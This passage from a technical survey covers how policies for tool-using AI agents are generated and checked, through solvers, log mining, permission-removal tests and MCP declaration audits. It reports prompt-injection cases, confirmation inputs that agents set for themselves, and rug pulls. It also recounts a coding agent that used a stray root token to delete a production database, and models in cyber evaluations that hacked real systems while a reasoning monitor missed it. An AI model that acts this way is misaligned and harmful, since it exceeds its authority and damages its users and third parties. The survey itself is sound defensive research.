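These guards were imperfect but still helped on 22 simulated customer-service tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. An agent with the policy in its prompt succeeded in all ten attempts on five tasks. Repeating the policy before every action raised that number to six, and automatically generated guards raised it to 11. Current models would probably write better guards than the 2024 and 2025 models in this study. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a version for a visual agent-building tool. Like other prohibitions, the guards cannot enforce a duty such as notifying attendees.

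### Searching for violations with a solver

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) automates the fourth check, on stated invariants. A language model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, records of normal tasks, and cases in which an attack succeeded. The normal tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing ones.

The rules do not test raw text. They test a fixed list of facts about each call, such as whether the tool sends data out, where an input came from, and whether the user still has to approve something. Because each fact has a limited number of possible values, a solver called Z3 can consider every combination. For each invariant A, it looks for a combination of facts r and a decision v such that:

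Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

In words, r is a possible combination of facts, and the policy P's decision for it, v, violates the invariant. Suppose an invariant forbids the calendar agent from emailing any address that came from an outsider's text. A draft policy might block such addresses only for tools labeled "high risk". If `send_email` lacks that label, the solver will return the gap as a counterexample, and the model will revise the rules. Once the solver finds no more violations, an administrator reviews the policy, and the software enforces it without further changes.

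In tests with four models, this process reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 3.1–6.9% to zero. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, it reduced the rate from 3.6–11.1% to at most 0.7%. However, it also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to 17 percentage points.

The rules did not transfer to new tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the agent, completed 60% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks under rules developed on AgentDyn, but only 10% under rules developed on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded when rules were transferred in either direction, largely because the rules blocked so much. The method therefore needs examples of normal work with the same tools, as well as their specifications. A company that adds a new server to its agent may have to collect those examples before the agent is useful again.

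The solver's proof covers only the listed facts and the stated invariants, and it assumes that the facts are correct when the agent runs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues' claim that a clean result "guarantees the absence of conflicting rules or exploitable loopholes" is therefore too strong. Some of the facts depend on a language model's judgment, such as whether an input came from an untrusted source. If the model gets that wrong, the policy can allow a forbidden call even though the proof is correct.

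Hazard analysis can supply invariants, but a solver cannot check whether the list is complete. Suppose the only invariant about email is that the calendar agent may not email an outside address without the user's confirmation. A solver could prove that the policy satisfies this invariant for every possible call, and the agent could still email Bob, a colleague, about the user's medical appointment.

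## Inferring policy from logs, code and observed behavior

The generators described so far start from text such as tool declarations, user requests or company rules. Another line of research, which predates AI agents by many years, infers policies from what people and programs have already done. It can supply facts that declarations leave out, such as which calls anyone actually makes.

### From access logs to rules

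Many companies assign permissions to job roles. Role mining takes a table of who holds which permission and looks for a small set of roles that reproduces it. IBM and Oracle already sold role-mining products when Xu and Stoller (2014) addressed a harder version of the problem in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*. They start with a log of who did what to which resource, together with facts about the people and resources, and produce access rules based on those facts. These rules can also cover people and resources that do not exist yet.

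Their worked example has three log entries, in which a lecturer adds a score to the gradebook for course CS601, the same lecturer reads a score in it, and a teaching assistant adds one. The algorithm picks an entry and describes it by its attributes. It then replaces specific values with relationships, so "teaches CS601, and the gradebook is for CS601" becomes "teaches the course that the gradebook is for". After merging and simplifying the candidates, it returns one rule that lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in that course's gradebook.

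This rule lets the assistant read scores, although the log never shows an assistant doing so. The guess was right because the university's original policy allowed it. The same three entries would have produced the same rule even if the university had wanted to stop assistants from reading scores.

Some guessing is unavoidable. A log gives only a lower bound on what people may do, because few people use every permission they have. Xu and Stoller therefore score each policy P on three things at once, with lower scores being better:

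cost(P) = size(P) + w₁ · (permissions granted but never logged, per user) + w₂ · (share of log entries that P would block)

The weight w₁ depends on how complete the log is. In the experiments, it is 35 for a log that shows every permission in use and 15 for one that shows 60% of them, so the algorithm generalizes more freely when the log is less complete.

Xu and Stoller had no real logs, so they generated some from policies they already had and measured how well the algorithm recovered those policies. With complete logs, it reconstructed the policies in all four case studies exactly. With logs showing 60% of permissions, the mined and original policies had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.60 for copying the log. These are strong results for recovering an existing policy, but they do not show that the policy was a good one.

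Xu and Stoller consider it typical for logs to be at least 90% complete. Their evidence is a role-mining study in which nobody knew the true policy. An agent that got its tools last week will have a much less complete log.

### Why frequency is a poor guide

Logs can also contain actions that nobody should have been able to take. Xu and Stoller handle this by dropping low-quality rules. One quality measure they propose is how often people used the permissions a rule covers.

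An invented log shows what a simplified version of this filter would do for the calendar agent. Over three months, the agent sent 100 emails:

| Recipient | Emails | Reason (not in the log) |
|---|---|---|
| People attending the event | 94 | The user moved a meeting |
| `archive@notes.example` | 5 | Text planted in an invitation told the agent to send copies there |
| `events@hotel.example` | 1 | The user moved the annual staff retreat |

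Suppose the miner drops any rule that accounts for less than 2% of the log. It produces this policy:

```
allow send_email when address in event.attendees
allow send_email when address == "archive@notes.example"
```

Without a rule for the hotel, next year's email to it will fail, while the attacker keeps receiving copies. Lowering the threshold to 1% allows the hotel but still allows the attacker's address, and raising it above 5% blocks both. No threshold allows the hotel and blocks the attacker, because the abuse happened more often than the legitimate exception.

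Xu and Stoller's method reports to a human analyst, as suspected errors, the entries it drops. In this example, it would report the hotel but not the attacker. The 94 ordinary emails might also include the one that told Bob about the user's medical appointment, which a log of recipients cannot show.

Cloud providers routinely offer tools that generate policies from logs. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer reads up to 90 days of recorded activity for a user or role and drafts a policy that allows the services and actions it finds. An administrator reviews and edits the draft. Most 90-day windows will miss a job that runs once a year, so the administrator has to remember to add the permissions it needs. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) aims to produce rules that people can understand.

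### From program runs and code

Specification mining, which Glenn Ammons, Rastislav Bodík and James Larus described in 2002, applies a similar idea to software. Their program recorded how other programs used a library and summarized the common sequences of calls as a state machine. A program that departed from the usual sequence might contain a bug. Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, runs a program many times and reports conditions on its values that held every time, such as "this number is never negative".

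For the calendar agent, a sequence miner could learn that `send_email` follows `update_event`, which is close to Doshi and colleagues' second requirement. A tool like Daikon might report that no meeting starts before 9:00. This could be company policy, or perhaps nobody has needed an early meeting yet. Both methods assume that most observed behavior is correct, and neither can distinguish a rule from a coincidence without more runs or a person's opinion.

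Code analysis doesn't require waiting for a program to act. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) presents Stowaway, a tool that checks whether Android apps request more permissions than their code can use. It lists the system functions an app calls, looks up the permission each one needs, and compares those permissions with the ones the app requests.

The lookup table was the hard part to build because Android's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, and Felt and colleagues found six errors in it. They modified Android to record every permission check, then ran automatically generated tests on 85% of the programming interface, correcting and adding tests by hand where the generator failed. They found 1,259 functions that required a permission, so the documentation covered about 6% of them.

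A tool declaration is also documentation, so a generator that relies on declarations may have the same problem. That remedy would also work for some tools. For example, running `update_event` on a test calendar with a dummy attendee would show whether it sends email.

About a third of the 940 apps that Stowaway checked requested permissions they did not use. More than half of those had only one extra permission, and 6% had more than four. Felt and colleagues conclude that developers were trying to follow least privilege but were confused by poor documentation. However, Stowaway checks only whether the code uses each permission, so a weather app that secretly sends text messages would pass because it uses its messaging permission.

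Code and its comments can also contain exceptions that a general description omits. In a bookstore project that Mostofa and colleagues analyzed, the documentation says that publishers may view their own books. The code defines a book's owner as the publisher's username, and a comment adds that a publisher called Dante may see one book that belongs to William. A generator that read only the documentation would deny Dante access to that book. Policies that developers have already written can be unreliable sources, since between 40.6% and 55.7% of those in the projects, depending on the language, failed the language's own validator.

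### Comparing apps with their descriptions

Catching the weather app requires evidence of what users expect. Two projects took that evidence from app descriptions in Google's app store, which makes them the closest precedents for generating prohibitions from tool declarations.

In *WHYPER*, Pandita, Xiao and colleagues (2013) asked whether an app's description gives any reason for a permission the app requests. For each permission, they used Android's technical documentation to list the things it protects and the actions an app can take on them. The contacts permission, for instance, covers email addresses, which an app can send to. WHYPER parses each sentence of the description into a logical structure and looks for a thing and an action from the list. The sentence "you can share the yoga exercise to your friends via Email and SMS" doesn't mention contacts, but WHYPER links it to the contacts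 permission by matching "email" and treating "share" as a kind of sending.

The test covered 581 apps and three permissions. People read all 9,953 sentences and marked 763 that explained a permission. Precision is the share of WHYPER's selections that were correct, and recall is the share of the marked sentences that it found:

| Permission | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Read contacts | 91.2% | 79.1% |
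| Read calendar | 83.7% | 85.1% |
| Record audio | 75.9% | 79.7% |

A keyword search had about the same recall as WHYPER, but its precision was 41.6 percentage points lower on average. For the contacts permission, it wrongly selected 265 sentences, many of them like "contact me if there is a bad translation", while WHYPER wrongly selected 18. Keywords did better at labeling tools in Yan's test, but app descriptions are advertising copy and contain many more misleading words.

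WHYPER causes a needless warning when it misses an explanation for a permission, but it makes a suspicious permission look justified when it detects an explanation that isn't there. It made the second error on at least one sentence in 109 of the 581 descriptions. Some errors came from the language tools of the time. For example, WHYPER did not connect "blow into the mic to extinguish the flame" with recording audio, which a current language model would do easily.

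The method has other limits that reading descriptions more accurately would not fix. Pandita and colleagues state that WHYPER is not designed to detect lies. They also did not expect it to work for internet access, because nearly every app uses the internet and few descriptions explain why. A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence for a prohibition unless developers normally explain that kind of access.

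Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues (2014), in *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions*, looked for apps that behave differently from others with similar descriptions. Their system, CHABADA, worked in four steps:

1. It found 30 topics in the descriptions of 22,521 apps, such as "weather" or "music".
2. It sorted the apps into 32 groups with similar topics.
3. It listed the sensitive system functions in each app's code.
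4. It ranked the apps in each group by how unusual their functions were.

One app for finding London restaurants was grouped with navigation and travel apps. It used the phone's location and the internet, as the others did, but unlike them it also read the phone number, the device identifier and the list of user accounts. It sent this information to an advertising service that its description did not mention.

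A member of the team examined the five most unusual apps in each group, 160 in all. Of these, 26% acted against their users' interests without disclosing it, another 13% did something unexplained, and 61% were fine. The same person had helped develop the system, which could have influenced their judgment of borderline cases.

The team then tested CHABADA on 172 known malicious apps without training it on any malware. It flagged 56% of them, along with 16% of the benign apps. The detection rate fell to 24% when the team put all the apps in one group instead of grouping them by description.

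A 16% false alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking. In a store with 100 malicious apps and 9,900 benign ones, CHABADA would flag 56 of the malicious apps and about 1,584 of the benign ones, so only about 3% of the flagged apps would be malicious. CHABADA is better used to rank apps for a person to inspect, as in the first test.

CHABADA also flagged two poker games because they did not collect personal information. So many apps in their group contained intrusive advertising software that leaving it out was unusual. Gorla and colleagues acknowledge that the system can determine only whether behavior is common. A generator that learned from a collection of calendar agents would have the same problem. If most of the agents copied event titles into their emails, the generator would treat that as normal and write no rule to protect the medical appointment.

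### Removing something and running the task again

Two systems from 2026 directly test whether an agent needs a particular action or permission. They run a task, remove that action or permission, and run the task again.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to Agent Skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that tool declarations do not cover. One real skill, "deep-work", is described as recording work sessions and charting them. Its instructions also have the agent send the report to someone on Telegram and collect network settings and command history. Whether such an action is acceptable can depend on the request, because a user may well want a report sent to a colleague.

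For a user request p, SkillScope counts a sensitive action a as excessive if

not authorized(a, p), or unnecessary(a, p)

SkillScope combines the skill's instructions and code into one graph of possible actions. A language model picks out actions that do not clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. For each one, a model writes user requests that should lead the agent to that action. SkillScope then runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the action disabled. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still did what the user asked.

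On 200 human-labeled skills, SkillScope scored 94.5% on F1, which combines precision and recall. Wu and colleagues then ran it on 68,312 public skills. It found suspicious actions in 8,328 and confirmed that 6,590, nearly 10% of the total, take at least one action that goes beyond what some plausible request requires. These counts do not measure how often users make such requests.

SkillScope also repairs the skills by putting a condition in front of each excessive action, so the agent takes it only when the user's request calls for it. This reduced excessive actions by 88.6% and did not stop any tested task from succeeding. Part of the repair is an English sentence in the skill's instructions, which is weaker than a policy enforced by separate software because the agent's own model has to interpret and follow it.

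*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful requests that an attacker plants in the instruction files programmers put in code projects for coding agents to read. It leaves the instructions in place but removes the permissions the agent would need to carry out the harmful ones. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to rename a function, and the file tells it to upload an archive to another computer first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the copying program and to connect to the other computer.

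Aletheia runs the task once with all three permissions and once without each of them, which takes four runs. Every run starts from the same files and ends with the same functional tests. A permission p is unnecessary for the task if

the full run passes, the run without p passes, and A(without p) ⊊ A(full)

where A is the set of operations that the agent's isolated environment allows. The last condition guards against a test that changes nothing. If another permission covers the whole folder, for example, removing permission to read one file in it has no effect.

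Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and three of 85 benign ones. Each benign file took about 44 seconds and cost about $0.22. The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every file was tested with one model, GPT-5.5, and the same small task, renaming a function. Almost anything an attacker adds is unnecessary for that task. Attacks that misuse access the task needs would be harder to detect. The false alarm rate could also differ on other tasks, and even on this one, three out of 85 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

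Shi, Chen and colleagues avoid concluding too much from a single test. A failed run does not show that the removed permission was needed, because the agent may have failed for another reason. Two permissions can also each be unnecessary only while the other is available. If the calendar agent can notify attendees through either `update_event` or `send_email`, the task succeeds with either one removed, but a generator that forbade both would leave the agent unable to notify them.

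A necessity test can also flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. If an agent saves a backup before changing an event, the test would count the backup as excessive because the agent could finish the task without it. Aletheia's test would miss the leak to Bob, because the task would fail if the agent lost permission to email him. SkillScope might catch the leak, because its model also accounts for whether the request authorized the source of the data. A finer test could remove the appointment's title from the email and check whether Bob still learns the new time.

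### What each kind of evidence can show

These methods have different blind spots, and they become available at different times:

| Evidence | When it is available | What it could show about the calendar agent | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool declarations | Before the first run | `send_email` accepts any address | Effects that the text omits |
| Descriptions of the agent | Before the first run | Its job is to resolve scheduling conflicts | Lies and unstated functions |
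| Code and tests of the tools | Once someone has the code or a test account | `update_event` also emails attendees | Behavior that the analysis or tests do not reach |
| Logs | After a period of use | Most emails go to attendees | Rare legitimate actions and past abuse |
| Runs with something removed | Once someone has tasks and a way to judge the results | Listing tomorrow's events does not require email | The needs of other tasks |

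Declarations and logs are most useful together. Removing the logged calls from those the declarations permit leaves the calls the agent could make but never has. If the calendar server offers a `delete_event` tool that the agent has not used in three months, a generator can propose forbidding it. If forbidding it is a mistake, the user will probably notice the next time they want an event deleted. But this method cannot find the emails to the attacker's archive, because they are in the log.

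Declarations show what an agent could do and logs show what it did, but neither shows what it should be allowed to do. Each method that goes beyond learning common behavior takes that judgment from people: WHYPER from what developers tell their users, SkillScope from the user's request, Aletheia from tests of the finished work, and the solver-based ActGov from cases already known to be attacks. A generator that has only declarations and an unlabeled log needs another source, such as a hazard analysis or a human reviewer of its output.

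## What tool declarations leave out

A generator can misclassify a tool whose declaration is accurate. Even if it classifies every tool correctly, it can miss a danger that no declaration mentions. Declarations may omit facts about a tool's behavior, the people its actions affect, other authority available to the agent, the environment, later changes to the tool, or the effect of using several tools together.

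### Undeclared behavior

One MCP tool is described as converting a local PDF file to Markdown, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. A generator that uses only the description would have no basis for forbidding the tool's use on confidential documents.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, found this tool in a study of 2,214 servers written in Python. They extracted each tool's declaration and the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, then had a language model judge whether the two matched. Because the model's answers depended on how they phrased the question, they asked it once whether the pair was consistent and once whether it was inconsistent, then asked a third time to settle any disagreement.

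Of the 17,030 tools with a description, the model judged that 1,907 (11.2%) had one that did not match their code, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description at all. The true number of mismatches is probably somewhat higher. Reviewers found five mismatches among 200 tools that the model had judged consistent, and eight false alarms among 200 that it had judged inconsistent. If those error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, about 2,200 (13%) have a mismatch.

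Many of these mismatches matter little for a list of prohibitions. In the most common kind, at 35%, the description overstated what the code does, which usually just makes the agent fail at its task. This becomes dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool for placing exchange orders is described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submits the order immediately. A generator could reasonably leave out an ask rule for this tool because it seems to ask already. Undeclared side effects, such as sending data elsewhere or changing file permissions, were the main problem in about a quarter of the mismatches.

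An input called `confirm` can mislead a generator in a similar way. MCP lets a server ask the user a question through the client, but some clients cannot pass the question on. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the code of servers from a sample of 1,000 projects and found 168 tools that ask for confirmation by default before a destructive action. When the client cannot relay the question, 38 of these tools do not run, 30 run anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can supply itself.

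Yao and colleagues also tested how models handle a confirmation input. They planted an instruction in the data that the agent read, telling it to delete a note but not mentioning the confirmation input. Models tried to delete the note in 169 runs and succeeded in 127 by setting the confirmation value themselves. The schema shows that the tool requires a confirmation, but not who has to give it.

Other evidence can supply some of what a description omits. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, compared four kinds of evidence on 16 MCP-style tools, eight harmless and eight malicious. The malicious ones were variants of real open-source tools with hidden behavior and unchanged descriptions. One database tool, for example, also sent the records it retrieved to an outside address. A fixed set of logical rules decided which tools to reject, first from the descriptions alone and then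 with one more kind of evidence at each stage:

| Evidence added | What it can reveal | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | What the author claims | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| System-call trace | Files, network connections and programs used during a run | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Mock run | Data read, requests sent and changes made, with simulated services | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
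| Source code | Behavior that the test runs did not trigger | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

Descriptions alone could not separate the malicious tools from the harmless ones, as expected when a malicious tool has the same description as the original. Adding the system-call trace, a record of what a program asks the operating system to do, improved accuracy because the rules then cleared the five harmless tools, but they did not reject any more malicious ones. A trace can show that a tool opened a network connection but not whether the tool was making an ordinary request or stealing data, which a mock run can often show.

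The source code revealed another malicious tool, but it also caused the rules to reject two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller that can run programs and capture the screen, which an administrator's tool can legitimately do.

With only 16 tools, one different decision changes accuracy by about six percentage points, so the ranking of the last three stages is uncertain. The scoring also counts a tool as accepted if the rules admit it with restrictions, and every harmless tool they admitted had restrictions. The large gain from running the tools at all is more convincing. For a tool on another company's server, the agent's operator usually cannot trace the program or read its code and can only make test calls with dummy data.

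### Missing context

An accurate tool description may not be enough to determine whether a call is acceptable. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of how MCP servers handle files, treats authorization separately from whether a description matches the code. A tool accurately described as able to read any file on the computer could still read a password file against the user's wishes.

The calendar agent's declarations likewise do not show that Dana organized the budget review, that Bob should not hear about the user's medical appointment, or that the company forbids moving board meetings without an assistant's approval.

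A generator's options for handling a missing fact depend on where that fact is recorded. Software can look up organizers and attendees in the calendar, but whether Bob may learn a detail also depends on the user's wishes, so enforcing the rule may require asking the user. The rule about board meetings may be in a staff handbook that the generator can read. If only the assistant knows that rule, someone has to supply it to the generator.

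The server's author could not have supplied most of this information, because a calendar server has the same declarations at a hospital as at a bank. Ravindran and Deochake therefore give their software a separate profile for each task. The profile states, for example, whether the task may use the network or handle sensitive data. With these profiles, the rules judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. The researchers designed the scenarios and rules together, so this result shows only that such rules can express the right decisions once somebody supplies the context.

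### Authority the agent finds

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, founder Jer Crane was using the agent, Cursor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it hit mismatched credentials. It searched unrelated files and found an access token with root-level authority at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It then deleted the database and the backups stored with it in a single command.

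The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reported that the company had not realized the token allowed the deletion, and that it eventually recovered the data. The article advised caution about the details because some came from the chatbot's account.

A coding agent usually has tools for reading files and running commands, and their declarations would not have mentioned this token. Anyone who can read a token can generally use it, so permission to read files let the agent delete a database. Banning named tools does little if the agent still has a general-purpose tool such as a shell, as Takashita (2026) also found in *Reachability, Not Observation*.

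A generator could easily write a prohibition for this case: "The agent must not use credentials that the user did not supply for the task." Enforcing it is harder because a command with a borrowed token looks much like a command with an authorized one. Keeping tokens out of files the agent can read and giving each token only the permissions it needs would be more dependable. A generator can help by searching the agent's files for credentials before the first run. It could then treat each credential as an undeclared tool and look up what it permits.

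### False assumptions about the environment

A specification can also be based on a false statement about where the agent is running. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target's computer. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

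In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A generator given the same prompt might well have left out any rule about outside systems, since the agent supposedly could not reach them.

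In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. At the time, Anthropic thought a clearly scoped prompt would probably have kept the models off the internet. By September, after further investigation, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

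To test this, researchers edited the evidence in the original records and reran the models from points within them. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior until that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company it recognized as real, went ahead with the attack significantly less often after researchers added clues that it was unauthorized.

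A written scope may therefore help with some models, but it is not dependable. Anthropic later recreated the exercise with a stated scope that contained no solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently on real systems.

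The software that enforces a specification should not rely on the agent's account of its environment either. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. A rule that blocked every network address outside a fixed list would have worked whether or not the prompt was accurate.

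The calendar agent could face the same problem if someone connected a test calendar to the company's real mail server. The declaration of `send_email` would look the same, so a tester would have to check the connection, for example by sending a message to an address they control.

### Changes after approval

A specification covers the tools as they were when the generator read their declarations. A server can change what a tool does after the user has approved it, an attack security researchers call a "rug pull". *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that the work that formalized this attack included no large-scale measurements, so it does not show how common the attack is.

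Agent Skills are especially exposed because users approve a skill once and the approval lasts. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which security researchers used a skill to run live ransomware. Once approved, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts. The skill format allows capabilities to be declared but does not require software to enforce the declaration.

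A skill can also instruct the agent to run a script that downloads more code from the internet. Whoever controls the download can then change what the skill does without altering any file that the user approved.

A client can detect a changed declaration by storing a fingerprint of the text at approval and comparing it with a new one each time the server sends its list of tools. If the fingerprints differ, the client can block the tool until the generator has produced new rules and someone has reviewed them. This check does not cover the code behind the declaration, so the malicious tools in Ravindran and Deochake's test would have passed it because their descriptions were the same as the originals.

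An operator who runs the server locally can install a fixed version of the code, which prevents most unnoticed changes, but not changes to anything the code downloads later. If another company runs the server, the operator can only rerun the tests from time to time and hope to notice a difference.

### Harmful combinations

Declarations describe tools one at a time, but calls that are acceptable separately can cause harm together. The order can matter too, because sending an email before reading a private record is safer than sending it afterward. An agent with n tools has n × (n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools. The calendar agent has six. An agent with 40 tools has:

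40 × 39 = 1,560

An agent with 40 tools has 1,560 ordered pairs of different tools and 59,280 ordered sequences of three different tools. A language model could assess every pair, but few people would carefully review 1,560 assessments. Labeling tools by their effects leaves fewer combinations to review. Yan's ten action types have only 90 ordered pairs of different types, and one rule about reading private data and then sending a message can cover many pairs of tools.

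Ravindran and Deochake give the example of a tool that queries a database and another that updates GitHub projects. Both are harmless alone, but an agent that uses them in that order can copy private records to an outside service. The researchers also tested a version of their policy without the rules about combinations. It still gave correct results in all 12 single-call scenarios, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

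Other combinations of calls cause harm because their effects add up. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent that has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. It books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel, and both bookings succeed, which puts it 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. A rule against any single booking over 1,500 euros would have allowed both calls, whereas a limit on the running total would have stopped one of them, as long as the total included bookings still in progress.

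Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a calendar agent that could disclose only a limited amount of information in total. Without a guard, an agent based on the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permitted individually. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose still allowed 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

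### Violations that no single run reveals

Pandey and colleagues also argue that some violations are undetectable even with a complete record of a run. In their example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may share when the user is free or busy, but not why. The calendar has the same free and busy times in two situations:

| | Situation A | Situation B |
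|---|---|---|
| Reason for a busy period | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Free slot the assistant offers | Slot 10 | Slot 11 |

Each offer is acceptable by itself, since the slot is free and the message gives no reason. But if the assistant offers slot 11 only when the user has an interview, a colleague who knows the pattern can infer the interview from the offer.

The policy that forbids this compares runs. Let D(t) be the calendar information that the assistant may use in run t, which here means the free and busy times. Let α(t) be the relevant part of what it discloses, which here is the slot. In simplified notation, any two runs t and t′ with the same request must satisfy:

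if D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′)

The two situations violate the policy because the free and busy times match but the slots differ. From this definition, Pandey and colleagues show that checking runs separately cannot work:

1. A run compared with itself always has the same disclosure, so no single run violates the policy.
2. A monitor that examines runs separately and never raises a false alarm can flag a run only if that run violates the policy by itself.
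3. No such run exists, so the monitor flags nothing and misses every violation.

A more capable model would not help, because the evidence is not in the run. Pandey and colleagues illustrated this by having nine language models judge the example one action at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked it, and the ninth blocked it three times but also blocked a harmless control once. When given both runs side by side, eight models detected the violation in every trial, and Llama 4 Maverick detected it in 17 of 30.

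The proof is sound, but it depends on three assumptions, and the result may not hold if any of them is relaxed. The first is that the monitor never raises a false alarm. A monitor could stop the leak by blocking every message after the agent has read the reasons for busy periods, but it would also block most legitimate scheduling. The second is that the monitor has access to only one run. Comparing runs can reveal the violation, but if the agent's choices are partly random, this requires many runs and gives only statistical evidence.

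The third assumption is that the agent has some freedom in what it discloses. A rule that requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot removes that freedom, because the same free and busy times always lead to the same offer. Software can check that rule in a single run. A generator can therefore use it in place of a prohibition that nobody can check, although the assistant becomes less flexible.

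Pandey and colleagues also describe preventing the leak by generating each disclosure only from information the agent may use. The calendar agent's `list_events` tool returns every detail, so the server would need another tool that returned only free and busy times. The agent could then no longer use the reasons for the busy times to make better choices, such as leaving a gap after a difficult meeting.

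The theorem does not show that agents often leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did so in 80 runs designed to detect it, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Budgets and limits on total disclosure are probably more pressing for most agents, and a monitor that remembers earlier calls can enforce them.

### What better labels and narrower agents would fix

One could argue that these gaps come from poor declarations and overly general agents. Servers could help with some gaps by supplying richer labels, as Doshi and colleagues propose, and developers could help with others by giving each agent a narrower purpose.

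Richer labels would help most with effects that a server's author knows about but has not declared. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools on public MCP servers have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step. But adding hints would achieve little unless clients also changed. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect to MCP servers, and in 39 of them a destructive hint had no effect on whether the user was asked to confirm.

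Applications could close much of this gap without new labels. Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the application did not enforce human approval by default. If every application asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, that figure would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools mislabeled as safe. Users would also have to answer many more questions. Among tools that the researchers' software had wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Accurate labels would then be useful mainly for removing unnecessary questions.

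Labels would also have to cover relationships between calls, which MCP's hints do not cover. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools and found that servers often supply the hints. But the hints cannot fully express any of the features needed to prevent failures like the one in the travel example. A richer declaration could mark a flight as non-refundable or include a way to hold a seat until the agent has booked the hotel.

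A narrower agent has fewer combinations to check, and its developer can write down more of the relevant context. But narrowing the task is not enough if the agent's authority stays broad. The PocketOS agent was working on a staging task but could still delete the production database.

| Gap | Effect of richer labels | Effect of a narrower agent |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared behavior | Closes honest omissions but not false declarations | Leaves fewer tools to test |
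| Missing context | Small, because the facts belong to the user or company | Large, if someone writes the facts down |
| Authority the agent finds | None | Closes the gap if the agent has no shell and cannot read stray credentials |
| False assumptions about the environment | None | Limits the damage but does not correct the assumption |
| Changes after approval | Small, because labels can change too | Leaves fewer tools to monitor |
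| Combinations within a run | Large for data flows and refunds, if software tracks earlier calls | Large, because there are fewer pairs |
| Patterns across runs | Can mark data that must not influence a disclosure | Closes the gap only if the agent never receives that data |

Someone also needs to verify richer labels, because a server's label can omit the same effect that its description omits. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that MCP server registries compare declarations with code before publication. Their method requires the source code, so it cannot cover a hosted service whose code is private.

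## Measuring a generated specification

Gaps in tool declarations carry over into any list of prohibitions built from them. Anyone who wants to rely on such a list needs to know how much of it is right and how much is missing, though what is missing is much harder to measure.

### Precision and recall

For a generated specification, precision is the share of its prohibitions that are valid, and recall is the share of all valid prohibitions that it contains:

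precision = valid prohibitions generated / all prohibitions generated

recall = valid prohibitions generated / all valid prohibitions for this agent

Suppose a generator writes 16 prohibitions for the calendar agent and reviewers accept 12. Precision is 12/16, or 75%. Recall is unknown because nobody has a count of all the prohibitions the agent should have.

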